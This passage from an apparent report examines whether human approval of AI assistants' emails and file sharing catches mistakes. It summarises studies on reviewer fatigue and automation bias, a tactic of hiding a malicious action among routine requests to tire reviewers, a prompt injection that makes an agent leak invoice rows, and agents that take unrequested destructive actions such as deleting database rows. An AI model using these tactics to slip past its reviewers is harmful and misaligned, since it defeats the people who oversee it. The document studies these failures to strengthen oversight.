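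Many repeated jobs send nothing outside the firm. Engadget's *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks* quotes an example from Google for a photographer. When an enquiry arrives, Spark takes the client's name and the date from the email, adds them to a spreadsheet and creates a folder. Requiring approval before sending or sharing would not delay this job, because it involves neither, though a reply to the enquiry would have to wait.

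The manager's Friday progress report to a client is different. The assistant can gather the figures and write the text, which is probably most of the work. But if she is on a plane on Friday afternoon, the report does not go out. She loses little working time, but the report may be a weekend late. More importantly, she still has to remember it every Friday or arrange for a colleague to approve it.

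According to Engadget, Google warns against scheduling sensitive tasks, particularly ones that run while the user is offline, and advises users to keep an eye on tasks in case Gemini needs something. A user who follows this advice still has to supervise the job, even if she doesn't have to click. That seems sensible for a report with financial figures, because a wrong figure in the spreadsheet would otherwise go to the client every week until someone noticed.

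### Giving colleagues access to files

When a colleague asks for access to a folder, the manager may need only a few seconds to click, so most of the lost time is the colleague's. He cannot start on the drawings until she sees the request. If she is on site all afternoon, he may lose half a day, which her own account of her time won't include.

Requests from colleagues are better suited to automatic approval than requests from clients. An assistant could check whether the colleague is on the project team, but neither that check nor a person's quick click would catch a file in the requested folder that the colleague should not see.

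Many firms can avoid the wait without any AI by giving the whole team access when a project starts. An assistant also cannot help if the file belongs to someone else. According to Google (2026), Gemini, for example, can open only what its user is allowed to open, so the manager herself would have to ask the owner.

### What happened when programmers stopped approving each action

The office studies all kept the approval step, so the nearest evidence on removing it comes from programming. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use Auto mode in Claude Code ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

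Anthropic gives no method for this figure and does not say whether it compares these people with other users or with their own earlier work. It published the figure in a post announcing Auto mode as the default. If the comparison is with other users, the people who chose Auto mode may already have been producing more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large that problem can be. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while most of them took up AI coding tools. Early adopters were ahead of their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they had the tools. Output per active developer then rose 2.09-fold. But after comparing each developer with her own past and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers linked only a 1.46-fold rise to AI use, less than half of the apparent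 increase. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The 25% could also be too low. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all approval requests, so some people outside Auto mode may not have been clicking to approve either.

A larger difficulty is that Anthropic's figure does not measure the effect of removing the final review, which is the closest equivalent to the Send button. Auto mode instead removes requests that come during the work, before Claude Code runs a command. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of these a day, and a colleague can still review the finished pull request. In most set-ups, office assistants already search and write without asking, so they have much of this gain.

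### When output outgrows review

He and colleagues' study shows that when AI makes the earlier work faster, the people doing that final review can end up with more to check. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked for twice as many finished pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

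Reviewers kept up by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, and less thoroughly. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

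Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. These crude measures don't capture undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain, and email has no equivalent of undoing a change.

An office worker has fewer ways to cope than this company did. The company found more reviewers and bought automated ones, but the manager alone approves the mail her assistant drafts. If the assistant starts writing three times as many messages, she has three times as many to approve. She can spend longer on them, let them wait or click without reading.

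Most office workers are probably far from this limit. In an hour a day, the manager could review about 67 drafts like the budget reply, while the workers in Dillon and colleagues' study answered about 14 conversations a week. The limit matters more in a shared mailbox, or if easier drafting leads people to send messages they would not have written before. In that case, the click also gives the sender a reason to ask whether the client needs another email, a benefit the time calculations leave out.

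### Task by task

In the table, "mostly survives" means that most of the gain an assistant could offer by sending or sharing without asking remains when a person has to approve each item. Each verdict is a judgement, and the last column gives its basis.

| Task | What the click mainly takes away | How much of the gain survives | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight work for the user to read | Nothing | Mostly survives | Reasoning; similar practice in programming, from Anthropic |
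| Overnight email to another time zone | Elapsed time, up to a working day | Partly survives | Reasoning |
| Meeting where the organiser can see all calendars | Almost nothing | Mostly survives | Reasoning from product descriptions |
| Meeting that outsiders negotiate by email | Elapsed time and delegation | Mostly lost if replies are quick; partly survives if they are slow | Reasoning; Cranshaw and colleagues have users' estimates without approval, but no comparison |
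| Large numbers of short replies | Working time | Mostly lost | Calculation from assumed times |
| Reminders | Delegation | Partly survives | Extra answers estimated from use; effect of the click is reasoning |
| Customer-service replies | Working time, elapsed time and delegation | Mostly lost | Gain from suggested replies measured; comparison with automatic replies is reasoning |
| Record-keeping that starts with an email | Nothing | Mostly survives | Reasoning |
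| Regular report to a client | Delegation | Partly survives | Reasoning |
| Access to files for colleagues | Elapsed time, mainly the colleague's | Partly survives | Reasoning |
| Many more drafts than before | Working time, or care in reading | Partly survives | Measured in programming by He and colleagues; reasoning for email |

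## Does the person who clicks catch the mistakes?

Reading every draft does a project manager little good unless she notices when one is wrong. In several studies, people checked an AI system's work that contained known mistakes. They caught about two-thirds of the mistakes at best, and usually about half or fewer. In the largest study, they let through six out of seven dangerous actions.

None of these studies used ordinary office email. The closest one used replies to patients, and the doctors sent about two-thirds of the faulty drafts with the error still in them.

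### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks users for approval before it changes a file or runs a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click by reflex.

The person who clicks may well catch the mistakes, but we cannot tell from the approval rate alone. Suppose that 1,000 requests include 30 that the user ought to refuse. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 bad ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

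The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown more careless over those five months, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without an approval request, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. Such rules ought to remove routine requests first and leave the doubtful ones. A careful user would refuse those more often, so the later figure looks worse than it would without the rules.

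The same tool sometimes presents a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. So they are willing to refuse Claude, and Anthropic infers that they look at plans more closely than at single commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Few people care how Claude lists the files in a folder, but a programmer may reject a sound plan because she would rather do the job another way.

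An email draft is more like a plan in this respect. The manager has opinions about how to answer her client, so she will probably reject or rewrite many drafts. That would lower her approval rate, but it wouldn't prove that she catches errors, because she could soften the greeting and miss a wrong total in the next line.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

An experiment can avoid this problem by planting the bad request. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful could run.

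Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that get through, was therefore about 86% for people and 11% for the software.

The software check caught most of the testers' mistakes, blocking 800 commands they had approved. But testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check mistakenly let through, evidently because the rest looked harmless to them too. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

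Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests and eventually approve them without reading. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers who had seen few requests still approved about five dangerous commands out of six. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

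Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to justify making the automated check the default. The announcement doesn't include the experiment's false-alarm rates, the share of harmless actions that each side stopped. The comparison is incomplete without them, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. That probably didn't happen here, since Anthropic had measured a low false-alarm rate on its own staff's work in March.

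The testers' situation could have affected the result in either direction. They may have been less careful because they worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and because paid testers presumably want to finish. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. With over a thousand testers, chance is not a serious concern, but people protecting their own work might behave differently.

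Some evidence from Anthropic on real use points the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. Users chose their own mode and tasks, so the gap may not be due to the approval method. Some of the harmful actions may also have run without an approval request, under a rule the user had written earlier. Still, people working on their own projects did not reliably stop serious harm.

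### Could fewer requests catch more?

If every request tires the reviewer a little, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. An automated guard scores the risk of 125 actions by coding agents and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, C, and then gets worse. For request number ℓ, the chance that the reviewer judges it correctly is

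r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

When C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability falls to 60% by the 45th request and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

If the guard sends every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, nearly all because the reviewer is worn out. Sending only 64% of the actions lowers this to 42%. Sending fewer than that lets more through, because the guard allows too many dangerous actions without review. With C at 50, the best share to send rises to 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when the guard sends everything.

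An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones is enough to give it a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer is still alert enough to refuse the malicious action.

Turan acknowledges several limits. The fatigue curve was assumed rather than measured, and the main result follows directly from it. The 125 actions are deliberately difficult, and one person judged which of them count as dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

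Unlike Turan's reviewer, who starts out perfect, Anthropic's testers missed most harmful requests even early on. A rough calculation with their figures suggests that cutting the number of requests would help little. Suppose a person receives 100 requests, with ten harmful ones spread evenly among them, and catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first half and 5% in the second. She stops about 1.1 of the ten. If a guard sends her only 50 requests, including seven of the harmful ones, and lets the rest through unreviewed, she stops about 1.2. Nearly nine harmful actions get through in both cases. Fewer requests would help much more if the reviewer were good to begin with.

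The manager gets only a few drafts a day, so she is unlikely to reach her fiftieth request in one day, but someone who approves replies for a busy shared mailbox could reach it before lunch.

### Requests that hide what they allow

Even an alert reviewer can't refuse a harmful action if the request doesn't reveal the harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for a setting that lets an agent take any action without asking.

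User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the approval request was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). One such request was to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install a program, but the command runs whatever the file contains, and the request did not show the contents. In another report, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a dense script containing several commands, and offered to stop asking about commands of that type.

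These counts don't measure how often review fails, because most of the reports are complaints that users filed with the makers, and people don't file complaints after reading a request and refusing it. The counts do help explain why a person might miss a harmful action without being lazy.

In office work, a request to share a folder is similar to the setup file, because the person approving it can't tell from the name what is inside. A request to send an email can show the whole message. People will therefore probably catch fewer mistakes when they approve sharing a folder than when they approve sending an email, though no study has compared the two.

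The 80 reports in which nobody reviewed anything also matter for office work, because people are tempted to switch off approval requests that seem pointless. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either skipped all approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A manager tired of approving acknowledgements might choose "Always allow" for all email, and the assistant would then also send the budget replies without her approval.

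### Faulty drafts to patients

The best evidence on written messages comes from a simulation with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave each doctor 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when the child had a dangerous complication of diabetes.

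In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each received four faulty AI drafts. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of them, so about 53 of the 80 faulty replies went out uncorrected. Each error got past at least 13 of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in place. The number of drafts a firm's staff edit before sending is therefore poor evidence of how well they check them.

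The case of the sick child suggests why these errors are hard to see. Five of the 20 doctors noticed the error. The draft gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, none of which looked wrong in itself. To find the error, a doctor had to go back to the parent's message and work out what the draft had omitted.

The doctors were happy with the tool. Nineteen found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

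The study had 20 doctors and no real patients, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Because all the doctors worked from drafts, the study cannot show how many of these errors they would have made on their own. Doctors may also take more care in a real clinic. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes heavy editing in live pilots, which might suggest that they do. But nobody planted errors in those pilots, and Biro's doctors often edited drafts without correcting the errors.

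The error rate in the simulation was also unusually high. More than one draft in five was faulty, and a good assistant should do better. Biro and colleagues suspect that a lower error rate makes review harder. Because most of the drafts were sound, the doctors may have stopped looking for faults. If so, people would catch an even smaller share of a better assistant's errors.

The drafts' style may also hide mistakes, because a reader who judges a draft by how it sounds will miss the errors that matter. Researchers at Dartmouth built a tool that compares AI drafts with replies they had developed with health professionals, and used 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors in their analysis. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," the computer scientist Sarah Preum says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

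### Believing the machine from the first click

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many requests, it can affect the first one. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

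Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the machine's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Unlike a mammogram rating, which is a single category, an email draft is prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident text strengthens the bias, but found no study that tested this directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

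Mitchell and her co-authors also argue that the problem gets worse over time, because people who let a system do their work lose the skill and knowledge they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell's paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work. In the architecture firm, a manager who no longer looks up the figures herself may stop knowing roughly what the total should be. Reading the drafts carefully would slow this loss.

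### A better display and the same mistakes

If people miss errors because the evidence is hard to find, a clearer display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on websites and records its steps in text and screenshots.

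In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

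The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a short text linked to screenshots, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows that process while hiding a mistake in one of the steps.

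The researchers then built a fuller version of the checklist that linked each item to its evidence. In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new checklist and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new checklist and 271 with the ordinary record.

They were hardly more accurate with the new display, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 with the old one. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. When they missed an error, the new display raised their confidence that the answer was right from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

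The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still worrying, and the design probably explains it. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, but they followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick indicating that the requirement had been met.

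Participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and many redid the task in a browser. The manager could write her budget reply from scratch in about four minutes, so she won't spend that long approving one. If people catch about half of the errors when a researcher asks them to look and gives them several minutes, she will probably catch fewer in 30 seconds.

### When the draft makes the decision

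Some drafts contain no error but still settle a question the sender meant to decide herself. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) presents a randomised trial of this kind of influence.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis spend about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data on whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advice programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and switch options if the evidence clearly went against the one it favoured. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned options to favour.

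The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, even those who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Few of them seemed to notice, or at least to mention it. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

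These analysts did not miss any mistakes by following the agent, since both options were reasonable. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that someone who accepts a convincing argument has not necessarily given up their independence. The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap that could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

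The agent may have improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is not a fair test.

Office emails often involve a choice of response. When a client complains about a late drawing, for example, a manager can apologise, explain or offer a discount. If the assistant's draft apologises, she will probably send an apology, and a week later she may remember it as her own idea. That does no harm if she would have apologised anyway. But if the assistant tends to apologise and her firm sends a thousand of its drafts, apologising becomes the firm's policy without anyone having chosen it.

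### Would the manager do better with email?

The studies differ in what people reviewed and in how many errors there were to find.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the errors were | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Shell commands | One in a session | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues | Drafted replies to patients | 4 in 18 | About 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested mammogram ratings | 12 in 50 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
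| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from web research | 4 in 8 | 54% |

People caught the largest share of errors in the task where errors were most common, and the smallest share where they were rarest. This could be a coincidence, since there were only four tasks and they were very different, but it would make sense for people to search harder when they often find errors. A good office assistant makes few errors, so the manager's catch rate may be closer to those at the top of the table than to those at the bottom.

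She does have several advantages over Anthropic's testers. She can read an email without the knowledge of syntax that a shell command requires, and she knows the person who will receive it. The email goes out under her name, so she will have to apologise for any mistakes. Often she asked for the draft a minute ago and remembers what she wanted. She is therefore likely to notice if it is rude or answers the wrong question, and she can hardly miss that it is addressed to someone she never meant to write to.

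Having something at stake may help only a little. TecnoAndroid also reports five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut their accuracy to about a third of what it was without AI and nearly doubled their confidence. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

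She can also miss mistakes because an email is easy to read. A shell command looks like something that needs attention, but a well-written email is tempting to skim, and it reads just as smoothly with a wrong date or recipient. When the draft omits something, as in the case of the sick child, there is nothing on the screen to notice.

The person who clicks will probably catch most mistakes of tone and intention, some errors about facts she already knows, and few errors about anything she would have to look up. This is a judgement from related evidence, since nobody has planted errors in ordinary business email and counted how many the sender missed.

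Whether the approval step is worth the time depends heavily on her catch rate. Suppose again that a bad budget reply loses her an hour and that approval takes 0.9 minutes. If she catches a third of the bad replies, as the doctors did, approval saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts are bad. That threshold rises to 11% if she catches them at the testers' average rate, and to 30% if she catches only 5% of them, as the testers did after 50 requests.

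When a bad message could waste 100 hours, having a person approve each draft is worth the time even if she catches only 5% of the bad ones. This holds if more than about one draft in 330 is bad and she catches serious mistakes as often as minor ones.

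## How can the approval step be made cheaper without removing it?

The project manager spends time reading, editing and clicking to approve a draft, and the client has to wait. Most ideas for reducing one of these burdens increase another, or let through mistakes that the manager would have caught. Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas, and hardly any on email.

### Approving in the chat

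With draft-only access, the manager has to go to her mail program to send a draft. An approval card lets her approve it without leaving the chat. Murty and colleagues measured two seconds per switch, so going to the mail program and back takes about four seconds. Nobody seems to have timed the same approval in both the chat and the mail program.

A card may show her only the draft, whereas her mail program usually shows the client's message in the same thread. The doctors who missed the sick child's emergency could have found it only by going back to the parent's message, so a card should include the message that the draft answers.

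Approval also takes less work when the user can edit a draft as well as approve or refuse it. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent, asks for approval in its own window and lets the user only approve or refuse. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the 12 people in an hour-long trial, apparently the same 12 who worked out the aquarium savings, wanted a third option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button that opens an editor, and says the agent should pause if nobody answers. Without an edit button, a manager who spots a wrong date has to refuse the draft, explain the correction and approve a new version. On a busy day, she may let a small mistake pass instead.

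### Showing the risky parts first

A card could show the text below a list of the recipients, the attachments and any price, date or promise. It could also mark the assistant's guesses, such as that "the budget" means the newer of two spreadsheets. The manager could then check those items and skim the rest, which ought to cut her reading time. In the closest test, fuller prompts helped people catch more mistakes but made them slower.

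Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an AI agent. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file with a harmless-looking name, report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is the correct recipient.

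| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as recipient and file | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

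In the invoice scenario, the volunteer read in the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

When volunteers saw the exact details, they took seven seconds longer and caught 57% of the unsafe requests instead of 45%. If a bad message wastes an hour, showing the details saves more time than it takes when more than about 1.7% of drafts are bad.

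The evidence for the combined statement is weaker. After adjustment, volunteers who saw it approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, both groups approved 7 out of 30.

Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious and probably caught more than a manager would in ordinary mail. The researchers also made sure the statements were correct, whereas a real assistant would need software that traces where each file came from. The fuller prompts led people to refuse more harmless requests, and a manager who refuses a good draft has to write the email herself or ask for another one.

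A more forceful design makes the person think about the assistant's assumptions before she can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted fault that carried over into the draft. One group only had to click "Proceed". Another had to pick a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A third had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth answered both questions.

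The question about assumptions reduced people's reliance on faulty work the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm that let its staff vote on the design might well choose the less effective question.

These drafts were up to 651 words long. For a five-sentence email, a compulsory question could take longer to answer than the email takes to read, and people would soon learn to click through it. The question makes more sense for the occasional email that accepts a contract or quotes a large fee.

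### Reviewing drafts in batches

The assistant can collect drafts for the manager to review at set times instead of interrupting her for each one. This avoids most interruptions, which Jackson and colleagues put at 64 seconds each for email. But recipients wait longer, by an hour on average if she reviews every two hours. A long list also makes approval fatigue more likely, especially if it ends in an "Approve all" button.

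The direct evidence for batching is little more than users' preferences. Two of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption instead of spreading them out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of an interface for this kind of work, followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, they had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on its answers. Because they reviewed the conversations afterwards, no student waited for their approval.

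The tutors found the work repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's behaviour in response to the tutors' criticisms.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them choose the conversations most worth reading. Two suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all, but the researchers did not test this. In questionnaires, nearly all the tutors felt more competent after the changes, although they rated the workload slightly less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was near. These ratings are only weak evidence, since they come from eight tutors and about three weeks of use.

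The tutors still could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. They had also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. A better screen could not fix that. Colleagues who approve replies for a shared mailbox would also contradict one another unless they first agreed on, for example, when to offer a refund. A manager who removes the same gushing greeting from 20 drafts a day will probably stop correcting it if the assistant never learns to leave it out.

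Batching suits drafts that do not depend on one another. When each step builds on the last, a late review can waste time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents and repair their mistakes. People checked the work only at the end in one condition, and in the other they also checked at points during the task, chosen with a mathematical model to minimise the total expected time. They finished about 14% sooner with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

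Checking every step was no more popular. In interviews before the experiment, one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself." So for the site visit that needs three emails in sequence, the manager would do well to check the proposed date before the engineer and the contractor plan around it. She can review her acknowledgements in the next batch.

### One approval for a plan or a template

Suppose the manager has to remind ten subcontractors to send their drawings. She can approve the wording once, check a list of names and due dates, and let the assistant add them to each message. This saves nearly all the reading and clicking, but a mistake in the wording now reaches ten people, and a mistake in the list can give a subcontractor the wrong date. The method is safest if the assistant can change only the names and dates, because then the manager has seen every word that will go out.

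Approving a plan covers messages not yet written. The manager might approve the steps "ask the engineer for free days, confirm one with the contractor, tell the client" and let the assistant handle the emails. In Magentic-UI, users can edit the plan before accepting it and save it for reuse. Seven of the 12 people in the trial changed a plan, mostly to add their own preferences, so they evidently read it. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revision they had just requested.

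Approving a plan does not catch mistakes made while carrying it out. In the invoice scenario, a plan to send the auditor the totals would have been sound, but the fault was in the file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes how the programming agent Devin deals with this by having its user approve the plan at the start and review the finished change at the end. The office equivalent would be to approve the plan, let routine emails go out unreviewed, and check any message with an attachment or a price.

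### Standing permission with limits

If a manager gives the assistant standing permission to send, she no longer has to read and approve each draft, and messages don't wait for her. But she also loses the chance to catch mistakes before they go out. She can reduce that risk by limiting the permission to named recipients, her own organisation or one kind of reply.

Software can reliably enforce the limits on recipients because it only has to compare addresses. Enforcing a limit to "acknowledgements" requires judging what a message means. That is usually done by another AI model, which might treat "Thanks, we accept" as a harmless courtesy. Letting the assistant answer anyone who writes in is especially dangerous, because after a prompt injection its reply would carry the stolen figures back to the attacker. A list of named recipients prevents this unless the attacker controls an address on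 the list.

Google has moved towards basing approval on whether an email leaves the organisation. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) reports a 24 November announcement about other companies' AI agents that connect to Google's office apps. Drafting can stay automatic, but under rules that administrators set, the user must confirm email to people outside the company, changes to sharing in Drive and bulk edits. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) lists "sending emails" among the actions that need confirmation without limiting it to outside mail, so internal messages may not be exempt everywhere. Google also plans approvals that expire after a set time, which would help people who grant permission for one busy week and forget about it.

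Internal mail is safer on average, but a salary list can still go to the wrong colleague. Whether to review internal mail is a close call. At the 17 seconds assumed earlier for an acknowledgement, the manager takes 2.8 minutes to approve ten short notes to colleagues. If one note in a hundred would waste an hour and she catches a third of the bad ones, her review saves an average of two minutes per ten notes, before counting the time she spends on it.

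Narrow permissions might also keep people from granting broad ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their reports of damaged files that too many uninformative requests lead users to allow everything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that the software first block whatever is forbidden, then allow what is low-risk, and finally ask a person about the rest. It would sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The drawback is that broad categories stop harmless messages, while very fine ones need constant maintenance.

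### Sending after a delay

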